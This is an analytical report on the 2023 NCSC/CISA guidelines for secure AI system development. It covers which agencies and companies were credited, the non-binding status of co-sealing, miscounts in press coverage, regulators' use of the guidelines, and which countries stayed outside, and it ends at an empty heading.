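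A third version makes the sequence less clear. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published a copy, dated 27 November, that thanks only 16 organisations and omits Amazon, Hugging Face and Inflection. NCSC and CISA's *Ol guideline bilong secure AI system development* (2024), a translation into Tok Pisin, one of the official languages of Papua New Guinea, lists the same 16. The Australian centre put this translation online in June 2024. The translators presumably worked from the Australian copy, so the translation is not independent evidence that Inflection had dropped out by then.

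The Australian copy appears to come from an earlier text than the FBI's, judging by how each lists the publishers. The NCSC's press release refers to "Czechia's" agency and puts Estonia's two bodies on one line, as the Australian copy does. Claire W's post, published later that day, uses "of the Czech Republic" and gives the Estonian bodies a line each, as the FBI's copy does. The Australian copy also misspells Imbue as "ImBue", which the FBI's copy has right. If so, the list of contributors grew from 16 names to 19 and then shrank to 17, perhaps because some companies gave permission late or turned out not to have given it. This is a guess from small details, and agencies can alter a web page without changing its date.

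Neither lead agency gave a reason for the change when announcing the guidelines. Amazon and Hugging Face may have asked the agencies to remove their names, or the agencies may have listed them by mistake. Copies of the document therefore name different companies, and many of the news reports used a list that the agencies had replaced by the end of the week.

### Traces of partners in the text

The work of particular partners is visible only in the references. NCSC and CISA list three publications by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, on language models, attacks against machine learning, and the security of AI cloud services. They also list an introduction to AI by the Australian centre. Singapore's AI Verify appears twice, as a framework for testing AI systems and as free software. A note on software bills of materials refers to a guide from Japan's economy ministry. Most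 of the other co-sealing agencies, including those of France, Canada and Israel, have no work in the references.

NCSC and CISA also refer to work by three of the contributors. They name six open-source projects for testing the security of AI models, including one from IBM and two from Microsoft, and cite a Google paper on technical debt. They cite no publications by the other 14 contributors, although several of the research bodies among them exist mainly to publish on subjects like this one.

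A citation is weak evidence that the cited organisation influenced the text. All these documents were public, so an official at the NCSC could have found them without speaking to anyone in Berlin or Singapore. Neither the Singaporean nor the Japanese example came from an agency that co-sealed the guidelines. AI Verify belongs to Singapore's media development authority, and Japan's economy ministry was not one of the two Japanese bodies that took part. NCSC and CISA also cite many organisations that appear on neither list, such as the University of Toronto, the Center for AI Safety and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

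Most of the partners' documents are in the reading list at the end. Adding a document there changes none of the advice, so it would have been an easy way to please a partner that had asked for recognition. A company could also have rewritten a whole paragraph without being cited.

Among the partners outside the English-speaking countries, Germany has the best claim to have contributed to the text. Besides its three publications, its agency had a place on the panel at the NCSC's launch event for about 100 guests, with the British, American and Canadian agencies, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. The NCSC presumably chose panellists who knew the document, but its choice may also have depended on who could be in London that day.

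Shared wording is usually better evidence of an idea's source than a citation. NCSC and CISA's definition of a provider, including the phrase "under its own name or trademark", is very close to the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, although the note containing it doesn't credit the act. Someone involved in the drafting clearly consulted the proposal, but the wording doesn't show who. It could have been an official from one of the six EU countries among the co-sealers, but the proposal had been public for more than two years and every large AI company had studied it.

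### Companies advising themselves

The acknowledgements raise a worry about conflicts of interest, because companies that sell AI systems helped write the advice on how companies should secure them. They could have steered the agencies away from measures that are expensive or easy to check, and the public would have no way of knowing.

Parts of the text are consistent with this. NCSC and CISA ask providers to build in security controls "where possible" and to release models only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation". They don't say who should do the evaluation or what result should stop a release. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software firm AppOmni, called the guidance "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions". Another expert in the article, Hughes, objected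 that suppliers could ignore it. But TechFinitive linked the vagueness to the immaturity of AI regulation, and neither expert blamed it on the companies that had helped.

In their summary, NCSC and CISA say the guidelines are primarily for providers who use models hosted by an organisation or reached through an external interface. Many of these providers are customers of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, so the big developers were partly helping to write instructions for their own customers. This could have tempted them to push work onto those customers, and the guidelines do let a provider tell users which aspects of security are the users' own responsibility. But the guidelines also favour the customers in places, advising them to investigate the security of any outside model provider before choosing one and to treat third-party models as untrusted code.

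In defence of the process, the guidelines place much of the burden on the companies that helped with them, which a company trying to save money would be unlikely to propose. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* compared the approach to cloud computing, where the provider and the customer divide responsibility for security, but found that the guidelines put more of the burden and cost on suppliers. Providers should supply audit logs, which investigators need after an attack, at no extra charge. They should also make the safest setting the default, update their products automatically, and let outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

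The agencies also needed technical help. They had expertise of their own, as the NCSC's 2022 work on machine learning shows, but much less experience of running large language models for millions of users, which only a few companies had done by late 2023. The guidelines advise providers to treat a major change to a model's data or prompts like a new version of the software, and to let customers try the new model before it replaces the old one. Such advice could easily have come from people who had seen an update break their customers' products.

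A narrow group of contributors may not notice what it leaves out. NCSC and CISA tell organisations to hold their suppliers to the same standards as they apply to other software. Resilient Cyber pointed out that much software comes from volunteers who give it away and have no obligation to meet those standards. When a supplier falls short, the agencies only refer buyers to their existing risk policies. Hugging Face deals with freely shared models every day and would have been well placed to raise the point, and perhaps it did before its name came off the list.

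The contributors probably had little effect on the two features that matter most to this argument, the guidelines' vagueness and the rule that providers should take responsibility for their users' security. A specialist had already called the NCSC's principles "vague" in 2022, when the agency published them without partners. The rule about providers came from the Secure by Design paper of April 2023, before work on the guidelines had visibly begun. Companies had given input on that paper too, but Secure by Design mainly criticised their own behaviour. The contributors may have softened particular sentences in the guidelines, or they may equally have corrected technical mistakes. Only the agencies' files would show which, and publishing the contributors' comments would be the simplest way to address the concern.

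## The 23 agencies from 18 countries that put their names to the guidelines

CISA published the guidelines on Sunday 26 November 2023, at the end of the Thanksgiving weekend, when American agencies seldom announce anything. The NCSC, the other lead agency, dated its announcement Monday 27 November, though both agencies wrote that they were releasing the document "today". Monday began in London when it was seven on Sunday evening in Washington, and this time difference probably explains why CISA published on a Sunday.

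The NCSC arranged the official launch for that afternoon. It expected 100 guests from industry, government and partner countries, and named panellists from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and four national cyber agencies to discuss "the shared challenge of securing AI". By then the partners had already confirmed that they would co-seal the guidelines, and CISA's copy had been online since the day before.

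Several partners also announced the guidelines themselves. The NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and Singapore's agency dated their notices 27 November. The New Zealand and Japanese centres followed on 28 November, which began in both countries while it was still the afternoon of the 27th in London. The FBI posted a copy on the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

### The full list

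The names in this table come from NCSC and CISA's list of publishers. The last column describes each body as it was in November 2023.

| Country | Agency | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) | Cyber centre of a signals intelligence service |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (CCCS) | Cyber centre of a signals intelligence service |
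| Chile | Government CSIRT | Incident response team in the Interior Ministry |
| Czech Republic | National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) | Civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Estonia | Information System Authority (RIA) | Civilian agency for state computer systems and cybersecurity |
| Estonia | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-EE) | Cybersecurity arm of RIA |
| France | French Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) | Civilian cybersecurity agency |
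| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Israel | National Cyber Directorate (INCD) | Civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | Civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Japan | National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC) | Cybersecurity centre in the Cabinet Secretariat |
| Japan | Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy, Cabinet Office | Science policy secretariat |
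| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) | Cyber centre of a signals intelligence service |
| Nigeria | National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) | IT development agency |
| Norway | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NO) | Cyber centre of the National Security Authority, which works on protective security |
| Poland | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Government ministry |
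| Poland | NASK National Research Institute | State research institute |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Civilian cybersecurity agency |
| South Korea | National Intelligence Service (NIS) | Intelligence service |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lead | Cyber centre of a signals intelligence service |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lead | Civilian agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure |
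| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence service |
| United States | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Police and domestic security service |

CISA's alert on the day of release described the 23 agencies as "cybersecurity organizations". The description fits 16 of them, which have cybersecurity as their main job or one of two main jobs. The other seven mainly do something else. The NSA and South Korea's NIS collect intelligence, and the FBI investigates crime and foreign spying. Japan's science secretariat coordinates research policy, including policy on AI. Poland's digital ministry drafts laws, and NASK, an institute it supervises, does research and runs the registry for Polish internet addresses. Nigeria's NITDA sets standards for government computing and promotes the country's technology industry.

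Six of the 23 are intelligence services or belong to one: the NSA, the NIS, and the British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres. Twelve are cybersecurity bodies outside the intelligence services, such as Germany's BSI, which sits under the interior ministry, advises government and business, and certifies products. The other five are the FBI, the Japanese secretariat, the Polish ministry, NASK and NITDA.

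Some of these endorsements are more informative than others. The NSA and the NIS monitor attackers, so their agreement suggests that the advice fits the threats they see. Poland's ministry does not, so its endorsement mostly indicates that the advice suits government policy.

Four countries have more than one body on the list. The United States has three: CISA, which protects civilian government networks and infrastructure; the NSA, which protects military and classified systems; and the FBI, which serves victims of crime. Japan has its cyber centre and an office that worked on AI strategy, and Poland has a ministry and a technical institute. Estonia's two entries are the most closely related, since its cyber centre is part of RIA.

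It is harder to explain why South Korea switched to the NIS from its internet security agency, which had co-sealed the Secure by Design paper. The guidelines are addressed to companies, so the internet agency, which mainly helps companies and the public, seems a more natural choice than the NIS, which protects government networks. But the British led this time, and the NCSC was already working with the NIS. The two had issued a joint warning on 23 November about North Korean attacks on software suppliers.

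### Why published totals differ

The guidelines list NCSC and CISA first, followed by 21 partners, for a total of 23. Fourteen countries supplied one agency each, Estonia, Japan and Poland two each, and the United States three. Counting the names in other official texts can give 22 or 24.

The NCSC's press release lists only 22 agencies by country because it omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the only ministry among the 23. This was probably a slip and not a sign that the ministry joined late. The same release refers to 21 partner "agencies and ministries", and Claire W included the ministry in her blog post later that day. The ministry also appears in NCSC and CISA's *安全人工智能系統開發指引* (2024), a Traditional Chinese translation on the Australian centre's website. Like the Tok Pisin version, this translation seems to follow the early Australian copy of the guidelines.

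That translation produces a total of 22 for a different reason. The translators put Estonia's two bodies on one line, so the 21 partners take up only 20 lines. Claire W's list includes Singapore's agency twice, so its 22 lines of partners and the two lead agencies add up to 24.

Journalists and lawyers were unsure whether the figures they quoted included the lead agencies. TechRepublic reported that 21 agencies from 18 countries had endorsed the guidelines, but the 21 partners came from 17 countries, since the only British agency was one of the two leads. Infosecurity Magazine counted CISA among the NCSC's 21 partners, for a total of 22 agencies. Computerworld also gave a figure of 22, which may have come from the same misreading or from the NCSC's incomplete list.

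Two law firms made similar errors in counting the countries. The NCSC correctly wrote that agencies from "17 other countries" had joined, since the United Kingdom was the eighteenth. The headline of Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) adds those 17 to both lead agencies, which implies 19 countries. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *UK and U.S. Develop Global Guidelines for AI Security* counted "a further 15 countries" after the United Kingdom and the United States, when there were 16.

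The Polish ministry is the only endorsing agency that these mistakes could remove from the record. Poland still appears in the NCSC's press release because the release lists NASK, so a researcher who checked only the countries would not notice that the ministry was missing.

### Regions and alliances

Europe supplied the most countries and the most agencies.

| Region | Countries | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
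| Europe | 8 | 10 |
| Asia, including Israel | 4 | 5 |
| North America | 2 | 4 |
| Oceania | 2 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America | 1 | 1 |

The Five Eyes countries supplied seven of the 23 agencies, or about 30%, and the G7 countries supplied ten. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to both groups, so together the groups account for nine countries and 12 agencies, just over half the list. The United States had more agencies on the list than Africa and Latin America combined.

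The list also closely matches military alliances. Ten of the 18 countries belong to NATO, and another five (Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) are major non-NATO allies, a status the US government grants to close defence partners. Only Chile, Nigeria and Singapore are in neither group.

The NCSC and CISA could have ended up with such a list without choosing partners by alliance. Cyber agencies exchange warnings about attackers, which takes trust, and allied governments are more likely to have built that trust already. An agency can also approve a 20-page draft faster when it comes from a colleague it knows. However, South Korea's change of representative shows that its alliance did not predict which of its agencies would take part.

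### How the agencies presented the guidelines at home

Both lead agencies described the guidelines as a national achievement. The NCSC presented the other countries' support as a "testament to the UK's leadership in AI safety". CISA called the guidelines the latest in a series of American efforts on safe AI, after President Biden's executive order and CISA's own Roadmap.

Neither press release quotes anyone from the other 16 countries. In October, by contrast, CISA had published statements from several of its partners' directors about the Secure by Design paper. The partners' reasons for endorsing the guidelines have to come mainly from their own notices, some of which are very short.

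Japan had the clearest national reason to sign. According to SOFTIC, Japan's cybersecurity centre, NISC, announced on 28 November that it had signed the guidelines, and described them as a supplement to the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan had started that process as chair of the G7 in 2023, so NISC could present a British-led document to Japanese readers as technical support for a Japanese initiative. NISC also made a provisional Japanese translation. On the British side, Claire W had made the same connection to the Hiroshima process the day before.

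In its notice on the guidelines, New Zealand's NCSC referred to interim guidance on generative AI for the public service. It had helped write that guidance in July 2023 with the government's leads on data, digital services, procurement and privacy. Lisa Fong, the NCSC's deputy director-general, wanted developers to take "a secure by design approach". She also considered it vital that agencies and industry experts in different countries reach "a common understanding" of the risks.

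The NSA issued the guidelines to its national security and defence readership as a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet", the label it uses for its regular technical advice. Rob Joyce, its cybersecurity director, said he wished the agencies could "rewind time and bake security into the start of the internet", and that with AI they had the chance to do this from the beginning. Lindy Cameron had made the same comparison in her June speech.

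Singapore's agency was much briefer. It credited the British, repeated the document's summary almost word for word and gave no reason for joining. The Australian centre also reproduced the executive summary, but it marked the page as suitable for small and medium businesses, large organisations and government, a broader readership than the NSA had in mind. The translations into Traditional Chinese and Tok Pisin followed in June 2024. The centre may have intended them for neighbouring countries or for people in Australia who speak those languages.

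The French and German agencies both referred to the guidelines well after the launch. The French agency, ANSSI, prepared *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a general analysis of the risks to AI systems, for the AI summit in Paris. ANSSI wrote that it was "building on" the guidelines, which it credited to "over 20 international organizations", a loose description of 23 national bodies. Its footnote names CISA before the NCSC and gives the American release date, probably because ANSSI had consulted the American copy.

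Germany's BSI included the guidelines in a talk on 27 November 2025, two years to the day after the London launch. The slides, put online by the Austrian security centre A-SIT (2025), list the guidelines under joint publications and correctly identify the NCSC and CISA as the leads. *Cybersecurity authorities publish AI guidelines*, an article by the training company Haufe Akademie, opens by reporting that the BSI had published guidelines on AI. It then describes them as the result of work with foreign authorities and companies, so German readers could easily conclude that the BSI had led the project.

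A German company that mistakes the guidelines for the BSI's own work may be more likely to follow them, because it knows the BSI. The BSI also gets credit in Germany for work that the NCSC led. Both effects make co-sealing attractive, and they may be reason enough for an agency like Singapore's, which gave no reason for joining.

### Nigeria, Chile and the "Global South"

The NCSC wrote that its partners included agencies from all the G7 countries "and from the Global South". CISA's press release has nearly the same sentence but doesn't mention the Global South. The term has no official definition, but people generally use it for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Nigeria and Chile are the two countries on the list that probably fit.

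Nigeria qualifies on any common definition. It is the most populous country in Africa, and the World Bank classed it as a lower-middle-income economy in 2023. Chile is harder to place. It is in Latin America and belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, but the World Bank classed it as high-income, and it had been a member of the OECD, which consists mostly of rich countries, since 2010. Judged by income, only Nigeria's agency supports the NCSC's claim. Counting all Group of 77 members would add Chile and also Singapore, which is one of the richest countries in the world, but the list would still include only three of the group's more than 130 members.

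Nigeria's choice of agency is unusual. NITDA endorsed the guidelines rather than the national computer emergency response team, which works under the president's national security adviser. NITDA's job is to develop the technology industry, so it had more to do with the companies that might build AI systems. It probably also valued appearing beside the G7's cyber agencies, though neither lead agency explained how NITDA came to join.

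Nigerian readers got the news largely from American officials. Lagos Metropolitan's *Nigeria Joins Global Effort for Secure AI Unveiling International Guidelines* (2023) drew on Reuters and quoted Jen Easterly, CISA's director. It reported that the agreement was not binding and gave the correct number of countries. Njoya (2023), in *Nigeria and 17 Other Countries Sign Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, also quoted Easterly and correctly named all 18 countries. Both articles appeared on 28 November with Nigeria first in the headline, but neither quoted anyone from NITDA or explained what Nigeria hoped to gain. Njoya also wrote that companies "must" design systems with security built in, which makes the recommendations sound like rules.

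Chile's CSIRT endorsed the guidelines but did not mention them in its bulletin for 24 to 30 November, *Boletín de Seguridad Cibernética Nº 230* (2023). The bulletin covers more immediate problems, including fake websites that imitated the Chilean postal service and several banks, malicious emails that appeared to come from the tax authority, and new flaws in Google Chrome. Most of it consists of technical warnings, but it also has a news section where the guidelines could have appeared.

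The main item in that section is a meeting the team held on Monday 27 November, the day of the London launch. More than 80 people responsible for cybersecurity in Chilean public bodies and state companies came to hear about the team's services. The team's head, Cristian Bravo, discussed a proposed cybersecurity law and the national agency it would create. That agency, ANCI, announced on 2 January 2025 that it had begun work. Chile was setting up a new cyber agency and had good reason to seek foreign partners, so it may have joined mainly to build those ties. The team may also have publicised the guidelines outside its bulletin.

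The document shows no visible sign of input from Nigeria, Chile or most of the other partner countries. None of the panellists the NCSC named for the launch came from Africa or Latin America. The Nigerian and Chilean agencies may still have commented on a draft, as any partner could have. But the problems in Chile's bulletin, where criminals imitate banks and the post office, are very different from model theft and corrupted training data. Nothing in the guidelines is specific to countries that mostly buy AI systems from abroad.

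CISA had arguably reached further into the developing world in October through the OAS network of response teams, but the governments behind those teams did not each sign the Secure by Design paper.

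## What endorsement committed the agencies to

At the launch, officials often described the guidelines as an agreement between governments. In the NCSC's press release, Alejandro Mayorkas, the US homeland security secretary, called them "an historic agreement", and Jen Easterly of CISA spoke of a "collective commitment" by governments across the world. The NCSC wrote that they were the first guidelines of their kind "to be agreed globally" and listed the agencies as "signatories". CISA was more modest in its alert that Sunday, offering developers "recommendations" and "suggestions" without mentioning an agreement.

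The 23 agencies agreed on what developers ought to do, but none of them promised the others to do anything itself. Mayorkas seems to have meant this kind of agreement, because the rest of his sentence is about developers, who he said must invest in protecting customers at each step of a system's design. NCSC and CISA make almost the same point in their introduction.

Satter and Bartz (2023), in *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, reported for Reuters that 18 countries had signed on to a non-binding agreement with mostly general recommendations. A senior US official had also used the word "agreement", describing the document as the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors. The guidelines are non-binding, but "18 countries" is shorthand, since the publishers on the title page are individual government bodies and nobody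 signed anything. Satter and Bartz also noted that the agencies had left out harder questions, such as which uses of AI are appropriate and how developers gather their data.

Reporters generally understood that the guidelines had no legal force, and most of their mistakes were about who had agreed to them. Even AFCEA called the recommendations "nonbinding", despite its headline about 22 nations. It also mistook the NCSC for the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, an American agency.

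### The mistaken report that companies endorsed the guidelines

Computer Weekly was wrong to write that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had "endorsed and co-sealed" the document. NCSC and CISA name only government bodies as publishers, and the NCSC's list of "signatories" contains no companies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were contributors, and Amazon was listed as one only in some early copies.

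The mistake may have come from Paul Brucciani, an adviser at the security firm WithSecure, who said the four companies "are signatories". Computer Weekly and the British trade magazine Professional Security both printed his comment. The mistake was also easy to make because the NCSC had stressed its partnership with industry.

In the United States, a company that publicly promises a security practice and then neglects it can face a legal claim that it deceived its customers. Helping to write the guidelines does not come close to such a promise, though endorsing them might have.

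The companies cannot claim the agencies' approval either, because NCSC and CISA state in the disclaimer that nothing in the document implies endorsement of any outside organisation, product or service. OpenAI, for example, could not cite its place in the acknowledgements as evidence that 23 agencies considered its models secure.

### Why co-sealing creates no legal duty

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally makes a treaty through its head of state or government, its foreign minister, or someone it has given formal authority to sign. Co-sealing involves no such representative, and the NCSC wrote only that the other agencies had "confirmed they will endorse and co-seal" the text.

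Agencies can also make less formal arrangements, such as a memorandum of understanding in which two cyber centres might list the warnings they intend to exchange. The guidelines contain no such list, and an agency could have withdrawn its emblem the week after publication without breaking any obligation.

Companies gained no new legal duties either. Governments impose those through legislation or through regulators that already have the power to make rules, and the NCSC is not a regulator. Some co-sealing agencies, such as the Czech agency NÚKIB, do enforce cybersecurity laws, but they check companies against their national law, which co-sealing a British publication does not change.

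The guidelines are also worded as advice rather than rules. NCSC and CISA wrote most of them as a description of a provider that already behaves well, with sentences such as "You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management of any models", so the word "should" appears only about a dozen times. "Must" appears five times, mostly in general statements about the importance of security, and never with a penalty attached. Chris Hughes, a security adviser at the software firm Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, complained about the wording in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*. He was wrong that the guidelines use "should" 51 times, but right that a supplier may ignore all of the advice.

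The agencies also provide the information in the guidelines "as is" and accept no liability for loss or damage caused by its use, except where the law requires it. A company that follows every recommendation and still suffers an attack would find it hard to recover its losses from the NCSC.

Some partner agencies did more than they had committed to in the guidelines. The Australian centre produced translations of NCSC and CISA's text, including one in Simplified Chinese, and the Japanese centre produced a provisional translation.

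### The promise to review the guidelines

The only stated promise is in the blog post by Claire W, who wrote that the NCSC and CISA "commit to regularly reviewing these guidelines". This covers the two lead agencies but not their 21 partners. She gave no dates for the reviews, which need not lead to changes. She also welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented the guidelines.

No revised edition appears to have come out by December 2026. In April 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy still gave 27 November 2023 as the date of its last update. A month later, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, referred companies to the guidelines in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) without mentioning a newer edition.

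The NCSC and CISA may have reviewed the text privately and decided that it was still sound. Much of it is general enough to go out of date slowly. But the guidelines have only one short item on AI components that "trigger actions", such as amending files, and it advises little more than "appropriate restrictions". Ofgem revised its guidance after only a year, partly because energy companies were using more agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Security advice on such systems probably needed at least as much attention.

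British officials put their later work into other documents. The science ministry (DSIT) based a voluntary code of practice on the guidelines, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, and a European standard followed. This may have made a new edition seem less urgent in London, but it did not keep the promise, which CISA had also made. A British code does not help readers who still rely on the 2023 text.

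### Easterly's case for a shared statement

Easterly told Satter and Bartz that the guidelines mattered because so many countries had endorsed the same idea. She called them the first affirmation that AI should not just be about "cool features" and getting products to market quickly. In her view, the countries had agreed that security was the most important thing at the design stage.

In the guidelines, NCSC and CISA do not rank security above every other priority. They tell developers to design for security "as well as functionality and performance", and to weigh threats alongside user experience, legal requirements and other considerations. They describe security as a core requirement and secure by design as "a top business priority", not the only one. Calling the guidelines the first is also somewhat overstated, because the October edition of the Secure by Design paper had already covered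 makers of AI systems. However, the guidelines were more specific to AI, and more countries supported them.

A shared statement can still influence people who have no duty to follow it. An engineer who wants to delay a release for more security testing can show a manager that the company's government and 17 others recommend it. A company that sells in several of these countries can also follow one set of advice instead of comparing many. NCC Group's *News Reaction* (2023) gives some support to this view. Chris Anley, the firm's chief scientist, expected the guidelines to raise awareness among executives as well as engineers, and found the broad range of partners "encouraging". NCC Group sells security services, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the attention.

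### Whether regulators could use the guidelines as a baseline

Many state and federal laws in the United States require companies to take "reasonable" or "appropriate" security measures, but what this meant for AI was still largely unsettled in 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, argued that regulators might use the guidelines to establish a baseline, and advised developers to compare their practices with them.

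If an attacker steals customers' data through an AI system, the regulator has to decide what a reasonable company would have done beforehand. The guidelines would help to show what the company's legal duty required, because they were official, free, public and widely endorsed before the attack. A company that ignored them would have to explain why.

The argument is stronger for some recommendations than for others. NCSC and CISA advise providers to scan and isolate models from third parties, and to compute cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal tampering) as soon as they have trained a model. A regulator could check whether a company had done either. But the agencies also call for "appropriate access controls" and "appropriate and effective security evaluation", wording that doesn't help a regulator decide what "appropriate" means. They also accept that not all of the advice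 will apply directly to every organisation, so a company could argue that a particular recommendation did not apply to it.

Ofgem has come closest to using the guidelines in this way. It cites them in its advice on AI supply chains and again in an appendix on cybersecurity, where it tells companies to take account of the listed guidance. In a separate appendix, it says it may consider "adherence to standards and frameworks" when assessing whether a company has met its legal obligations. It can fine a company up to 10% of turnover for breaching licence conditions.

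That still falls short of a legal baseline. Ofgem calls its own document good practice that complements existing obligations, and it does not specify whether the guidelines count as one of the "frameworks". It also credits them to the NCSC and does not mention CISA or the other partners. A British regulator would probably have cited NCSC advice anyway, so the support of 17 other countries made no visible difference here.

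In its response to Ofgem's consultation on the first edition, the trade body Energy UK (2025) noted that guidance elsewhere "is used for compliance purposes" and asked Ofgem to clarify that Ofgem's guidance would not be used that way. Ofgem's sentence about standards and frameworks does not rule this out.

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, enforces the kind of duty Davis Wright Tremaine had in mind, but has made less use of the guidelines. Its *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* reminds organisations that they must take "reasonable steps" to protect personal information. It advises them to look up a product's past security incidents and ask how its owner defends against attacks. The regulator does not name the guidelines in its advice on these risks, even though Australia's cyber centre co-sealed them.

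No court ruling or enforcement decision is known to rely on the guidelines. Regulators settle many cases without publishing detailed reasons, so a regulator could have consulted the guidelines without the public knowing. Davis Wright Tremaine's argument is still a prediction, though a sensible one that one regulator's guidance partly supports.

### The argument over advice without enforcement

Hughes doubted that voluntary advice would change much. He told Dark Reading that security costs money and can slow a company down, and that people under pressure to reach the market quickly "tend to not do what they're not required to do". He also told TechFinitive that the guidelines offered little to organisations that already had decent security. If he was right on both points, the companies most willing to follow the guidelines may already have decent security and gain little from them.

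Joseph Thacker, the AppOmni researcher who had called the guidance vague, told AFCEA that the agencies had not mentioned misconfigurations at all and had not gone into detail on many new attacks. The word "misconfiguration" is missing, but NCSC and CISA do cover the problem when they advise providers to assess every new setting and make the default secure. Thacker's complaint about attacks is stronger, since the agencies give prompt injection only a few words.

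The main reply came from Brucciani, who told Professional Security that guidelines are "quick to produce since they do not require legislation". He was impressed by how quickly the NCSC and CISA had gathered their partners. He compared AI to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. Early advice might therefore do more good than a stricter law passed after companies have settled their designs.

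A binding text would have needed legislation in many of the 18 countries, which can be slow. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, which Dark Reading, contrasting the act with the guidelines, misreported as the EU passing the act. In the United States, Satter and Bartz reported, a polarised Congress had made little headway on AI regulation. Some governments might not have wanted legislation. France, Germany and Italy, for example, had just agreed to support codes of conduct for the most general AI models.

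Hughes said regulation could be bureaucratic and shut out younger companies. He hoped some suppliers would follow the guidelines to gain an advantage over competitors. Joseph Carson of the security firm Delinea told TechFinitive he hoped that more governments would endorse the guidelines and that this "might eventually lead to some form of regulation".

Speed is a good defence of the agencies' decision to start with guidance, but a weaker defence of their apparent failure to revise it in three years, since they could have done so just as quickly. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the British government was planning adjustments to legislation and new incident response measures for AI security threats. Ministers would need legislation, or a regulator with suitable powers, to make any of the 2023 recommendations compulsory.

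## The states that stayed outside

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration less than four weeks before the guidelines came out. Agencies from only 13 of those countries backed the guidelines. The table compares the 18 countries whose agencies backed the guidelines with the UK government's list of countries that agreed to the declaration.

| Supported | Number | Countries |
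|---|---|---|
| Both documents | 13 | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Guidelines only | 5 | Czech Republic, Estonia, New Zealand, Norway, Poland |
| Declaration only | 15 | Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Kenya, Netherlands, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |

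Russia supported neither document. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, bringing the number of countries that supported both documents to 14 and leaving four that had endorsed only the guidelines.

Governments joined the declaration by attending a summit, and the five countries in the middle row are not listed as represented there. The declaration is a short political statement, mostly about the risks of frontier AI, while endorsing the guidelines meant having a technical agency approve 20 pages of engineering advice. A country could therefore endorse only one without disagreeing with the other.

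The figures below show the difference by group as of November 2023. They do not count the European Union itself as a G20 member or as a supporter of the declaration.

| Group | Countries in the group | Behind the guidelines | Behind the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| G7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| G20 | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| European Union | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| NATO | 31 | 10 | 9 |
| Group of 77, without China | More than 130 | 3 | 11 |

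The Bletchley Declaration had much more support than the guidelines in the developing world and the G20. In the NCSC's press release, Donelan called the guidelines a "truly global effort", but that phrase describes the declaration better. The ten G20 countries that did not endorse the guidelines were Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye. Of the world's five most populous countries, only the United States had an agency that endorsed them. The two documents had the same number of supporters in the European Union, but only France, Germany and Italy supported both.

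### No record of invitations or refusals

None of the countries that helped to formulate the guidelines refused to sign them. The idea that some did comes from Computing's *UK cyber intelligence leads international standard on safe AI software development*, published the day after the launch. It reported that 21 countries had helped to formulate the guidelines and 18 had signed them, and that the NCSC had not said which ones withheld their signatures. But CISA's press release gives 21 as the number of partner "agencies and ministries", all of which co-sealed the document.

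Computing also listed "notable absences", among them Ireland, Sweden, Spain, the Netherlands, South Africa, Egypt, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. The list is accurate, but it doesn't show what any of these countries decided. Neither lead agency said at the launch whom it had approached, and no absent government is known to have said whether it was invited or whether it declined. Absence from the guidelines is therefore not evidence of refusal. An invitation could also have reached a country's cyber agency without any minister hearing of it.

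Asking the absent agencies might be a better way to settle the question than asking the NCSC, which British freedom of information law does not cover. The Dutch cyber centre, for example, is part of the justice ministry, and Dutch open government law covers ministries.

### Possible explanations

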